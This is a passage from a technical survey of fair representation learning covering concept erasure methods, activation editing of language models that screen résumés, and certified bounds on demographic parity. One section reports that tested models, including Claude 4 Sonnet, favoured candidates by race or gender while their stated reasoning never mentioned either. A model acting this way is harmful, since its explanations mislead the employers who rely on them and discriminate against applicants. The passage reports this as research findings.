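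INLP can also remove many dimensions from larger representations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty passes removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

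A representation *linearly guards* an attribute if, for any convex loss function, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. LEACE relies on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that this holds if and only if every group has the same average representation or, equivalently, every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

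If the groups have the same average representation, a linear predictor of the sensitive attribute can't beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation, so the groups also have the same average output. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with that average can't raise the expected loss. Conversely, if the average representations differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant guess lowers the expected logistic loss.

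Many projections meet the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. P then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the group averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction.

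The rescaling matters when columns have different units. Suppose the bank codes a steady income as 10 instead of 1. The difference between the averages then lies almost entirely along the income column, and a right-angled projection erases most of that column, with a mean squared change of 23.7. LEACE accounts for postcode being the better predictor of group, and its mean squared change is 9.5. A classifier retrained from scratch could get the same information from either version. The smaller edit is useful mainly when the later layers of an existing model still use the representation.

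Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, removing gender from BERT's representations and then predicting each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root mean square gap between women's and men's true positive rates across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of that reduction. The result after refitting is the relevant one for a data producer.

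### What a non-linear classifier can recover

Groups with equal averages can still have different distributions, as the prototypes showed. In the table above, a classifier that answers "Blue" when t is 1 or −2 and "Green" when t is 0 or 3 is right for 160 of the 200 applicants, the same as guessing from the postcode, which the projection was supposed to hide. A single cut-off can't reproduce this rule, because the Blue and Green values alternate along the line. Even so, guessing "Blue" whenever t is above a cut-off of 0.5, set by hand, is right for 140 applicants, because linear guarding limits only a linear predictor's loss.

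Nonlinear classifiers can still predict a sensitive attribute well from real models' representations after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the representations of CelebA photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of labels as task and sensitive attribute. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, because the group averages in a sample are only estimates. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Testing an erased representation with a linear probe on the fitting data therefore does not show how well it withstands other classifiers.

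Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated, no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering the attribute without destroying useful information. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an editor would have to find it to remove it selectively.

#### Erasure within each class

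Even perfect linear guarding can leave a linear signal of group membership among people with the same true label. Suppose a score averages r for people who will repay and d for people who will default, whatever their group. The average is then 0.6r + 0.4d for Blue and 0.4r + 0.6d for Green. Linear guarding requires these averages to be equal, which happens only if r = d, and then the average score is the same for people who will repay and people who will default.

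A bank could also make the averages match by shifting one group's scores. If r = 1 and d = 0, it could subtract 0.2 from every Blue score. Blue repayers would then average 0.8 and Green repayers 1, so a repayer's score would reveal information about their group, which it didn't before. He et al. prove more generally that when the task and the attribute are associated, no representation can keep a linear task signal while having equal group averages both overall and within each class.

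A test of LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A variant, task-conditional LEACE, removes the average difference between groups within each diagnosis instead of overall.

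| Measure (AUC) | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at the permitted task without giving better protection within a diagnosis. An existing defence that subtracts the average group difference, much like the bank's subtraction of 0.2, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis, raising its AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited representations. The case for the conditional variant is weaker where the association is weak. On CelebA, its advantage appeared mainly in the most strongly associated pairs, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant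 after correction for multiple testing.

#### An application to Alzheimer's imaging

*Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the zero-covariance condition into canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA takes two sets of measurements of the same people and finds a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The fair version first removes from each set the direction that covaries with sex, then runs ordinary CCA on the rest.

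The data covered 375 people, with brain thickness from MRI scans and levels of the protein tau from PET scans. A classifier predicted diagnosis from one set of fair features at a time. With the MRI features, the demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.010, compared with 0.026 after ordinary CCA, while the AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.782 to 0.773. With the PET features, the gap was 0.008 instead of 0.028, and the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.798.

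These improvements are small, as were the original gaps. Across five random splits of the data, the standard deviations for ordinary CCA were about as large as the gaps. Only 30 of the 375 people had Alzheimer's disease, so a test set with 30% of the data contains about nine of them. The classifier was also non-linear, and the guarantee from zero covariance covers only linear classifiers. The study shows that the constraint is easy to add, since fitting took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, but it gives little evidence about fairness in diagnosis.

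### Projection in a space of cosines

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, try to narrow the gap between linear and non-linear removal by changing the space in which the projection takes place. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the representation z with a long list of random Fourier features. Each has the form cos(ω · z + b), multiplied by a constant, with ω and b drawn at random.
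2. Average the list over each group, which gives one prototype per group.
3. Find the directions in which the prototypes differ, and project them out of everyone's list.

At the bank, t averages 0.2 in both groups, so LEACE has nothing left to remove. But cos(πt), which is −1 when t is odd and 1 when t is even, averages −0.2 for Blue applicants and 0.6 for Green ones. A projection applied to cosines can remove this difference. With enough random cosines, the averages describe nearly the whole shape of each group's distribution.

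In its simplest form, KINDER only gives the groups equal averages on the list of cosines, which is LEACE's condition in a larger space. A non-linear classifier trained on the cleaned list could still use other differences, such as how strongly two cosines vary together. Higher-order versions remove differences in covariance and higher-order statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence from the sensitive attribute only under further assumptions, for example that the chosen statistics are rich enough to identify each group's distribution after cleaning. In practice, the method is also limited by its use of a finite number of cosines and estimated averages.

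They compared erasure methods on BERT representations of the biographies and of tweets labelled by sentiment. The gaps below are differences in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Largest gap | Typical gap | Tweets: accuracy | Largest gap | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9 | 47.3 | 16.2 | 80.1 | 25.6 | 17.5 |
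| INLP | 80.7 | 45.5 | 14.9 | 79.8 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| LEACE | 80.7 | 45.2 | 14.5 | 79.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| KINDER | 81.9 | 41.5 | 15.2 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

KINDER did clearly better on the tweets, where LEACE slightly widened both gaps. On the biographies, however, the largest gap for any profession remained above 40 points, and LEACE had the smallest typical gap. KINDER's higher accuracy there may come partly from the cosines, which let a simple classifier draw curved boundaries, rather than from the erasure.

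KINDER can also be part of a network during training. On hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, a network trained with KINDER had an accuracy of 92.0% and a race gap (an average of several group measures) of 15.4, compared with 91.9% and 23.2 for the network without it. When a new linear classifier replaced the final layers, accuracy fell to 80.6% and the gap was 22.5. The largest gains on these records therefore came from using KINDER during training, and they aren't evidence for editing a finished model.

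### Keeping the directions that the task needs

INLP, LEACE and KINDER remove information without taking the task into account. At the bank, they would also remove information about income, which predicts both group and repayment. With the method in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the producer decides how much of this shared information to keep.

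Their starting point is an earlier method called sufficient projection. It looks for a small set of directions that contains everything the representation reveals about the attribute, so that the rest of the representation adds nothing once those directions are known. It then removes the whole set. The newer method, sequential fair projection, makes the same kind of search for the task label as well, and works as follows:

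1. Find the directions that predict the task but lie at right angles to those that predict the attribute. Keep these.
2. Find the directions that predict both, and rank them by how strongly they do so.
3. Add the shared directions back one at a time, training a new classifier each time.
4. Among the versions that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on validation data, choose the one with the smallest demographic parity gap.

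The 95% threshold is adjustable. Under the method's assumptions, each added direction can only reduce the error of the best possible predictor, and if there are no shared directions, that predictor is independent of the attribute. One of these assumptions is that a few linear directions capture everything relevant, which may be false for real data.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They also tested it on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, where the task was to predict who would open a deposit and the sensitive attribute was whether the person was over or under 25. Gaps are again in percentage points.

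| Method | Adult: accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Marketing: accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no erasure | 84.9 | 17.4 | 91.2 | 6.7 |
| INLP | 68.3 | 4.2 | 70.1 | 0.9 |
| Sufficient projection | 70.5 | 4.3 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Sequential fair projection | 76.9 | 3.8 | 89.7 | 0.5 |

Protecting task directions helped most on the marketing records, where sequential fair projection kept almost all the accuracy and the two older methods lost about 20 points. The Adult results are hard to interpret because a model that labels nobody in that dataset a high earner is right about 75% of the time. INLP and sufficient projection did worse than that. Sequential fair projection did only slightly better, at 76.9%, which is also well below 95% of the original accuracy.

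The advantage also depends on the fairness measure. When Shi and colleagues measured the largest gap over all cut-offs on Adult, it was 10.5 points for their method, 8.6 for INLP and 8.2 for sufficient projection. Shared directions bring back some information about the attribute, even if the average decision at one cut-off looks fair.

### Editing language models that screen job applicants

A language model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every piece of text at every layer, so there is no single representation from which to erase a sensitive attribute. An edit at one layer also changes what later layers receive. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the activations while the models were selecting job candidates to interview.

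The researchers gave each model the same real IT résumés with different names and pronouns, and measured the difference in interview rates. This comes close to a test of individual fairness, since the paired candidates are identical apart from race or gender. All the prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought the bias back. When the prompt included details of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

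The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either.

Their edit resembles a projection, but it moves activations to a midpoint instead of to zero. They averaged each group's activations on a separate set of artificial prompts and took the difference between the averages as the direction, after adjusting for how much each coordinate varies. If the averages along the race direction are 2 for one group and 6 for the other, the edit sets every activation's position along that direction to 4, at every layer and for every piece of text. It does the same for gender. In early trials, setting the position to zero worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

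After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés without names, where only membership of a college's alumni network indicated race, even though the directions came from prompts that stated race or signalled it through a name. Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models roughly halved the bias but generalized poorly to new prompts.

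Karvonen and Marks measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also recorded the share of all candidates invited to interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
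| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Closing an 11-point racial gap by raising the lower rate to the higher one adds only 5.5 points to the average, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would need to check how many people it selects as well as whether it treats them alike.

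The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that uses a closed model through its provider's interface can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks also had a narrower aim than cleaning data for release. They wanted to stop race and gender from affecting interview decisions, not to remove every trace of them from the model.

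## Bounding the unfairness of every classifier built on a representation

A data producer cannot test every classifier that consumers might train on a representation. But the total variation distance between the two groups' representations limits the demographic parity gap of every such classifier. If the distance is 0.2, no classifier that uses only the representation can approve Blue and Green applicants at rates more than 20 percentage points apart. The proof is short, but finding the distance, or an upper limit on it, from a finite sample is much harder.

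### The bound

Suppose an encoder sorts every applicant into one of three cells and releases only the cell number.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Blue applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of Green applicants | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

A lending rule gives each cell a probability of approval: w₁, w₂ and w₃. The Blue approval rate minus the Green one is then

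0.2w₁ + 0w₂ − 0.2w₃

This gap is largest in size, at 0.2, when the bank approves everyone in cell 1 and nobody in cell 3, or the reverse. With any number of cells, the worst rule approves exactly the cells that are more common in one of the groups. Its gap is the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance. It also equals half the sum of all the absolute differences, which here is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

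An adversary that guesses people's groups leads to the same number because, as with LAFTR's adversary, each approval can count as a guess of "Blue". Its balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of Blue and Green applicants that it identifies correctly:

balanced accuracy = ½[P(approve | Blue) + 1 − P(approve | Green)]

The gap is therefore twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. (If the result is negative, swapping the guesses makes it positive.) The best adversary guesses the group in which a cell is more common: Blue in cell 1, Green in cell 3, and either one in cell 2. If it guesses Blue in cell 2, it is right for 80% of Blue applicants and 40% of Green ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.6. Every classifier on this representation therefore satisfies

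demographic parity gap ≤ 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2

The bound uses balanced accuracy because ordinary accuracy can give the wrong gap when the groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants were Blue, an adversary that always guessed "Blue" would have an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The matching lending rule approves everybody, so the correct gap is zero, which is the gap that a balanced accuracy of 0.5 gives.

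Jovanović and colleagues trace the link between adversaries and unfairness to work by Feldman and colleagues in 2015 on the "80% rule", a US guideline that compares groups' selection rates. McNamara and colleagues proved the link for demographic parity, and Madras and colleagues proved it for further measures. Unlike the limit for equal opportunity, the limit for demographic parity doesn't require labels, so it also covers prediction tasks that haven't been defined yet.

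The limit cannot be any lower, because a bank could use the best adversary's guesses as its lending rule. But a bank that only wants to predict repayment may have a much smaller gap, since it has no reason to choose the most unfair rule.

### Why a weak adversary overstates fairness

Any particular adversary does at most as well as the best one, so its score gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance. A high score proves that a representation reveals the group, but if the score is near 50%, a better adversary might still be able to predict the group.

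In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed how large the difference can be. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet had mentioned another user, and used an adversary to remove information about the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. They then froze each encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the attribute. The two groups were the same size in the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

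| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, encoder without adversary | Attacker, encoder with adversary | Gap a consumer could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | at least 0.12 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | at least 0.26 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | at least 0.17 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | at least 0.15 |

The last column applies the formula above to the attacker's accuracy. In the sentiment and race case, the adversary's accuracy at the end of training was 49.0%, which would suggest a gap of only 0.02. The attacker had the same architecture and used the same data as the adversary. Its accuracy was even higher, at 59.7%, on tweets that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen.

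An attacker can outperform an adversary of identical design because the attacker trains on the output of a fixed encoder, while the adversary trains on the output of one that keeps changing. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, note that most methods give the adversary only one or a few small training steps between encoder updates.

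Stronger adversaries only partly helped Elazar and Goldberg. For sentiment and race, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Giving the adversary five times the usual weight reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Attackers also recovered the attributes from the tweets used to train the encoders, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting did not explain why the attributes remained recoverable. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score without checking it against an attacker trained afterwards.

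Later audits found the same problem in tables of personal data. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained representations against one family of neural networks and attacked them with others, on three datasets that included Adult and Heritage Health. The family used in training usually extracted the least information from the representations.

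Gupta and colleagues found an attack that works even with models no more complex than the original adversary. They rescaled each column of the representation to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a routine step before training a classifier. The sensitive attribute then became very easy to predict. An encoder can apparently leave information about the group in differences too small for a network to pick up during training, and rescaling enlarges them. Some of these "fair" representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than a network trained without a fairness loss.

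In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) repeated such attacks on the Adult dataset. They used a larger network to attack LAFTR, and they applied a simple preprocessing step before attacking the other two adversarial methods. The last row shows the results for their own method.

| Method | Accuracy on the main task | Adversary of the kind used in training | Later attack | Calculated limit for any adversary |
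|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL, Roy and Boddeti's method of making the adversary as uncertain as possible, looked perfect by its own test but did worst in the later attack. LAFTR's training adversary had a single layer of 8 neurons, while the attack used three layers of 200, so part of LAFTR's failure comes from a mismatch that a careful producer could avoid. However, testing with any attacker gives only a lower limit on how unfair a classifier built on the representation can be, not an upper limit.

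### What a certificate has to provide

A certificate is a proved upper limit on unfairness, usually with a stated probability of being correct. Jovanović and colleagues set out five requirements for one that a producer could use in practice:

- It holds with high probability for the dataset that the producer actually has. A limit on average unfairness over many imaginary datasets, such as one from an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the representation, promises nothing about this one.
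- It is valid for a finite number of people. Some methods replace total variation distance with an estimate that becomes correct only as the sample grows without end.
- It makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, for example that they follow a mixture of bell curves.
- It covers every classifier a consumer might choose, since the producer has no control over that choice.
- Somebody has calculated it on real data and obtained a value below 1. A demographic parity gap can never exceed 1, so a certificate of 1 says nothing.

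These requirements exclude many mathematically correct results. Gupta and colleagues proved that the mutual information between representation and group limits the gap of every classifier. In the three-cell example with equally large groups, this mutual information is 0.043 bits, and the lowest limit that follows from this figure alone is 0.24, not far above the true 0.20. But the producer has to know the mutual information, and can only estimate it for a neural encoder. Gupta and colleagues' method gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than the adversarial methods they tested, but Jovanović and colleagues count it among the methods without a strict certificate.

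### Fair normalizing flows

The best adversary compares how common a representation is in each group. With an ordinary encoder, many different records can lead to the same representation, and nobody can work out these frequencies exactly. Balunović and colleagues instead used normalizing flows, neural networks in which every step has an exact inverse. Each representation z then comes from exactly one record x in a given group, and its density follows from the record's:

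log p(z) = log p(x) + log |det(∂x/∂z)|

The last term corrects for stretching. If each record is a single number and a flow doubles it, the records spread over twice the range, so the density halves.

The method trains one flow for Blue applicants and another for Green ones, until both produce nearly the same distribution. Total variation distance cannot serve as the training loss because the best adversary's yes-or-no guesses give no gradient. Training therefore lowers the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a smoother measure that gives an upper bound on the total variation distance. In the three-cell example, that bound would be about 0.25.

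After training, the producer runs a sample from each group through its flow, compares the two densities for each person, and counts how often the best adversary would guess each group. Balunović and colleagues' formula requires about 3,500 people per group for 95% confidence that the true distance is no more than 0.05 above the estimate, and about 87,000 per group for a margin of 0.01.

The producer doesn't need a neural network for purely categorical records. It ranks each group's categories from most to least common and gives the same code to categories of equal rank. In the three-cell example, the ranked shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for Blue and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for Green, so the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Balunović and colleagues proved that no other one-to-one recoding gives a smaller distance. But Green applicants from cell 3 now share a code with Blue applicants from cell 1, even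 if one set of people usually repays and the other doesn't. To protect accuracy, the method can also rank categories separately for people with different predicted labels, and choose at random between the two codings.

On Heritage Health, the flows reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by 3.9%. On Adult, the 61.1% limit in the table above means the gap is at most 0.22.

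The weak point is p(x), the density of the original records, which the producer usually has to estimate from data. The guarantee then applies only to the estimated density. Balunović and colleagues proved a bound on the effect of estimation error. For example, if the estimated distribution for each group is within 0.05 of the true one in total variation, the true distance between the representations is at most 0.1 higher than the calculated one. They concede that the size of the error is often impossible to compute. As evidence that their estimates were good enough, they report that attacks on real data stayed below the calculated limits, including on Adult, where the attack reached 59.6%. This is reassuring, but a better attack might have gone higher.

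Jovanović and colleagues object that reliable density estimates require restrictive assumptions about the data, which violates their third requirement. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for estimating densities, but admit that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored. Sinigaglia and colleagues also note that the producer must know each new applicant's group to choose the right flow, must train a flow for every group, and cannot make the representation shorter than the record.

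### FARE

Jovanović and colleagues' own method, FARE, avoids density estimation by allowing only a limited number of representations. It uses a decision tree, which sorts people into cells through a series of questions such as whether someone is over 24. Everybody in a cell gets the same representation, a typical record for that cell. When the tree chooses a question, it looks for the lowest value of

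(1 − γ) · Gini(label) + γ · (0.5 − Gini(group))

Gini is 0 when everybody in a cell is alike and 0.5 when two kinds of people are evenly mixed. A split therefore scores better when the people in each cell have the same label but come from both groups, and a higher γ puts more weight on mixing the groups.

With a fixed set of cells, finding the best adversary is a matter of counting. If the groups are equally large, its balanced accuracy is the larger group's share of each cell, averaged over the population. The three cells hold 40%, 30% and 30% of people, and the larger group's shares are 62.5%, 50% and 66.7%, which average 0.6 as before. FARE replaces each of these figures with a cautious upper limit:

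1. From the data used to build the tree, calculate a confidence interval for each group's share of the population. The standard Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for samples of any size.
2. From validation data that played no part in building the tree, calculate a similar upper limit on the adversary's success in each cell.
3. From the test data, average the cells' limits according to how many people fall in each. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, supplies a margin to add.
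4. Double the result and subtract 1.

The three steps have failure probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, which add up to 5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence. When the groups are unequal, the weights are adjusted using the interval from the first step.

The certificate depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose the observed shares exactly match the three-cell table, whose true limit is 0.20. The procedure gives a certificate of about 0.48 with 1,000 people in each of the three datasets, 0.28 with 10,000, and 0.23 with 100,000. More cells allow more accurate predictions but leave fewer people in each cell, which widens the intervals.

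Jovanović and colleagues' results show this trade-off. They varied the maximum number of cells under three settings, one favouring fairness, one favouring accuracy and one in between.

| Setting | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
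| Accurate | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the last row, the certificate is five times the measured gap. Some of the difference is a margin for sampling error. The rest arises because the gap was measured on one classifier trained for accuracy, while the certificate also covers consumers who try to discriminate.

Jovanović and colleagues tested how unfair such consumers could be on Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute. One representation had a certificate of 0.391, and the usual small neural network trained on it had a gap of 0.262. They then trained 24 other classifiers on it, including random forests and logistic regressions, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Several, including some trained for accuracy, had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below 0.391.

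The method is also fast, taking 3 seconds on Californian census data, compared with 19 minutes for fair normalizing flows and 57 minutes for Gupta and colleagues' method. Jovanović and colleagues also tried making cells by grouping similar records with k-means clustering, but this gave much worse gaps and certificates because the clustering ignores fairness.

The 95% confidence applies to a single representation. If a producer certifies 20 trees on the same data and releases the one with the lowest certificate, the probability that this certificate is too low can exceed 5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the producer would need to certify each tree with a failure probability of 0.25%, which would raise all the certificates.

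### FRG

A producer who uses FARE learns the certificate after building the representation. In October 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, introduced a method called FRG that reverses the order. The producer first chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. The method then works as follows:

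1. Set aside 10% of the training data.
2. Train an encoder on the other 90%, keeping as much information as possible while the predicted result of the later test stays within ε. Because this step reuses the same data many times, it widens the confidence interval to allow for overfitting.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary on the same 90%.
4. Let the adversary guess the groups of the people in the remaining 10%, and use a t-test to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the groups.
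5. If the limit is at most ε, release the encoder. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The producer gets only one attempt on the test data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck. FRG can therefore release an encoder that is too unfair only if the confidence limit in step 4 is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

That probability is taken over all runs, including those that release no encoder. Suppose δ is 10% and the encoder is too unfair in all of 100 runs. About ten might still pass the test by chance. Every released encoder would then be too unfair, and the guarantee would still hold. The share of runs that find a solution is therefore important for judging FRG.

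#### Results against six baselines

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult and Heritage Health, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on Californian income data, with marital status in five categories. They set δ to 10% and trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets for each value of ε, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on the first two datasets and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the third. The baselines were:

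- LAFTR and CFair, which use adversaries.
- Gupta and colleagues' method and two others that limit mutual information, ICVAE and LMIFR.
- FARE.

FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90%. LAFTR, CFair, LMIFR and Gupta and colleagues' method could meet the limits on validation data but often broke them on test data, even for the same prediction task. They failed more often when the consumer's task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself, especially for small ε. ICVAE met the limits for the main tasks on Adult and Heritage Health but also failed more often when the task was to predict the attribute. FARE met the limits on all three datasets. FRG generally predicted better than the other methods that reliably met the limits, particularly when ε was small.

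Some of the baselines' failures occurred because Luo and colleagues chose versions whose gap on validation data was no larger than ε. A version that barely meets that limit has a good chance of exceeding it on new people. FRG has a built-in safety margin. Aiming for a smaller gap might have reduced the baselines' failures, but they would still have had no guarantee. On Heritage Health, LMIFR, CFair and the method of Gupta and colleagues gave better combinations of prediction and average gap than FRG did, but they exceeded the limits more often.

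Twenty runs is also a small sample for checking a 10% failure rate. A method that failed 20% of the time would have two or fewer failures, and so appear to pass, in about one in five 20-run experiments.

#### Where the guarantee is loose

Luo and colleagues criticize FARE because the limits it certified were often several times larger than the ε they wanted. However, FARE's limit covers every classifier, while FRG's does so only if its adversary is the best possible, and in practice the adversary is an ordinary neural network. FRG's limit is tighter partly because it leaves out the risk that a better adversary exists.

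Another part comes from the t-test, which assumes that the average it examines follows a bell curve. This is reasonable for large samples but not exact. Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no such assumption, and found it too conservative. For Adult, setting aside 10% of the training data leaves about 2,500 people, of whom a third are women, so there are about 800 pairs of one woman and one man. Hoeffding's margin alone is then about 0.09, so even an encoder that revealed nothing would fail a test at 0.04 or 0.08.

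Strict limits can also make the representation useless. On the Adult dataset, Luo and colleagues tried ε = 0.035 with δ = 1% and varied how much the second step widens the confidence interval.

| Widening factor | Runs with a solution | AUC for prediction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | none | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | all | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 and above | all | 0.50 | 0 |

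In the last row, every run passed because the representation contained nothing useful. At less strict limits, the factor made little difference.

### When the assumptions fail

| | Fair normalizing flows | FARE | FRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | a separate code for every record | one of a limited number of cells | any list of numbers |
| The limit covers every classifier if | the estimated densities are accurate | the samples are independent | the adversary is the best possible |
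| Needs a new applicant's group | yes | no | yes |

All three methods assume that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population. Jovanović and colleagues broke this assumption when they copied the same records up to 32 times to study the effect of larger datasets. The certificates became much tighter, but the researchers warn that these certificates do not hold for the original population, since the copies contain no new information. In the three-cell example, copying 1,000 people 100 times would lower the certificate from 0.48 to 0.23 without making anybody's treatment fairer.

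Real datasets can contain milder versions of this problem. The Heritage Health data in the FARE experiments had 218,415 rows, more than the number of patients, which suggests that some patients appear more than once. A producer can reduce the problem by keeping one record per person or ensuring that no person appears in more than one cell count.

The assumption of an optimal adversary affects FRG most. Its adversary attacks a frozen encoder, as Elazar and Goldberg recommended, and is evaluated on people it has not seen before. But the attacks on LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL also used frozen encoders, and their success depended on network size and rescaling. A producer using FRG could train several kinds of adversary and test the strongest, correcting for the number of tests, but this would not prove that no better one exists. Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the adversary with Gupta and colleagues'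 mutual information bound, but it was so conservative that the representations had little practical use.

None of the guarantees covers a change in the population. If a tenth of all Green applicants move from cell 1 to cell 3 after a recession, the Green shares become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the distance from the Blue group rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A certificate of 0.23 would then be wrong, however large the original sample was. In general, if each group's distribution over the cells shifts by at most s in total variation, the limit rises by at most 2s, but a producer cannot know s in advance.

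An increase in Green applicants does not change the limit if they are spread over the cells as before, because the limit compares distributions within each group. Luo and colleagues point out that changes in the labels are also harmless, for example if more people in every cell default, since demographic parity does not depend on who repays. They leave changes in people's features or group membership to future work. Jovanović and colleagues ran a small test of such changes by building FARE's representation on Californian data from 2015 and evaluating it on data from 2016. The results were somewhat worse after one year, so a bank would need to recalculate its certificate regularly with new applicants.

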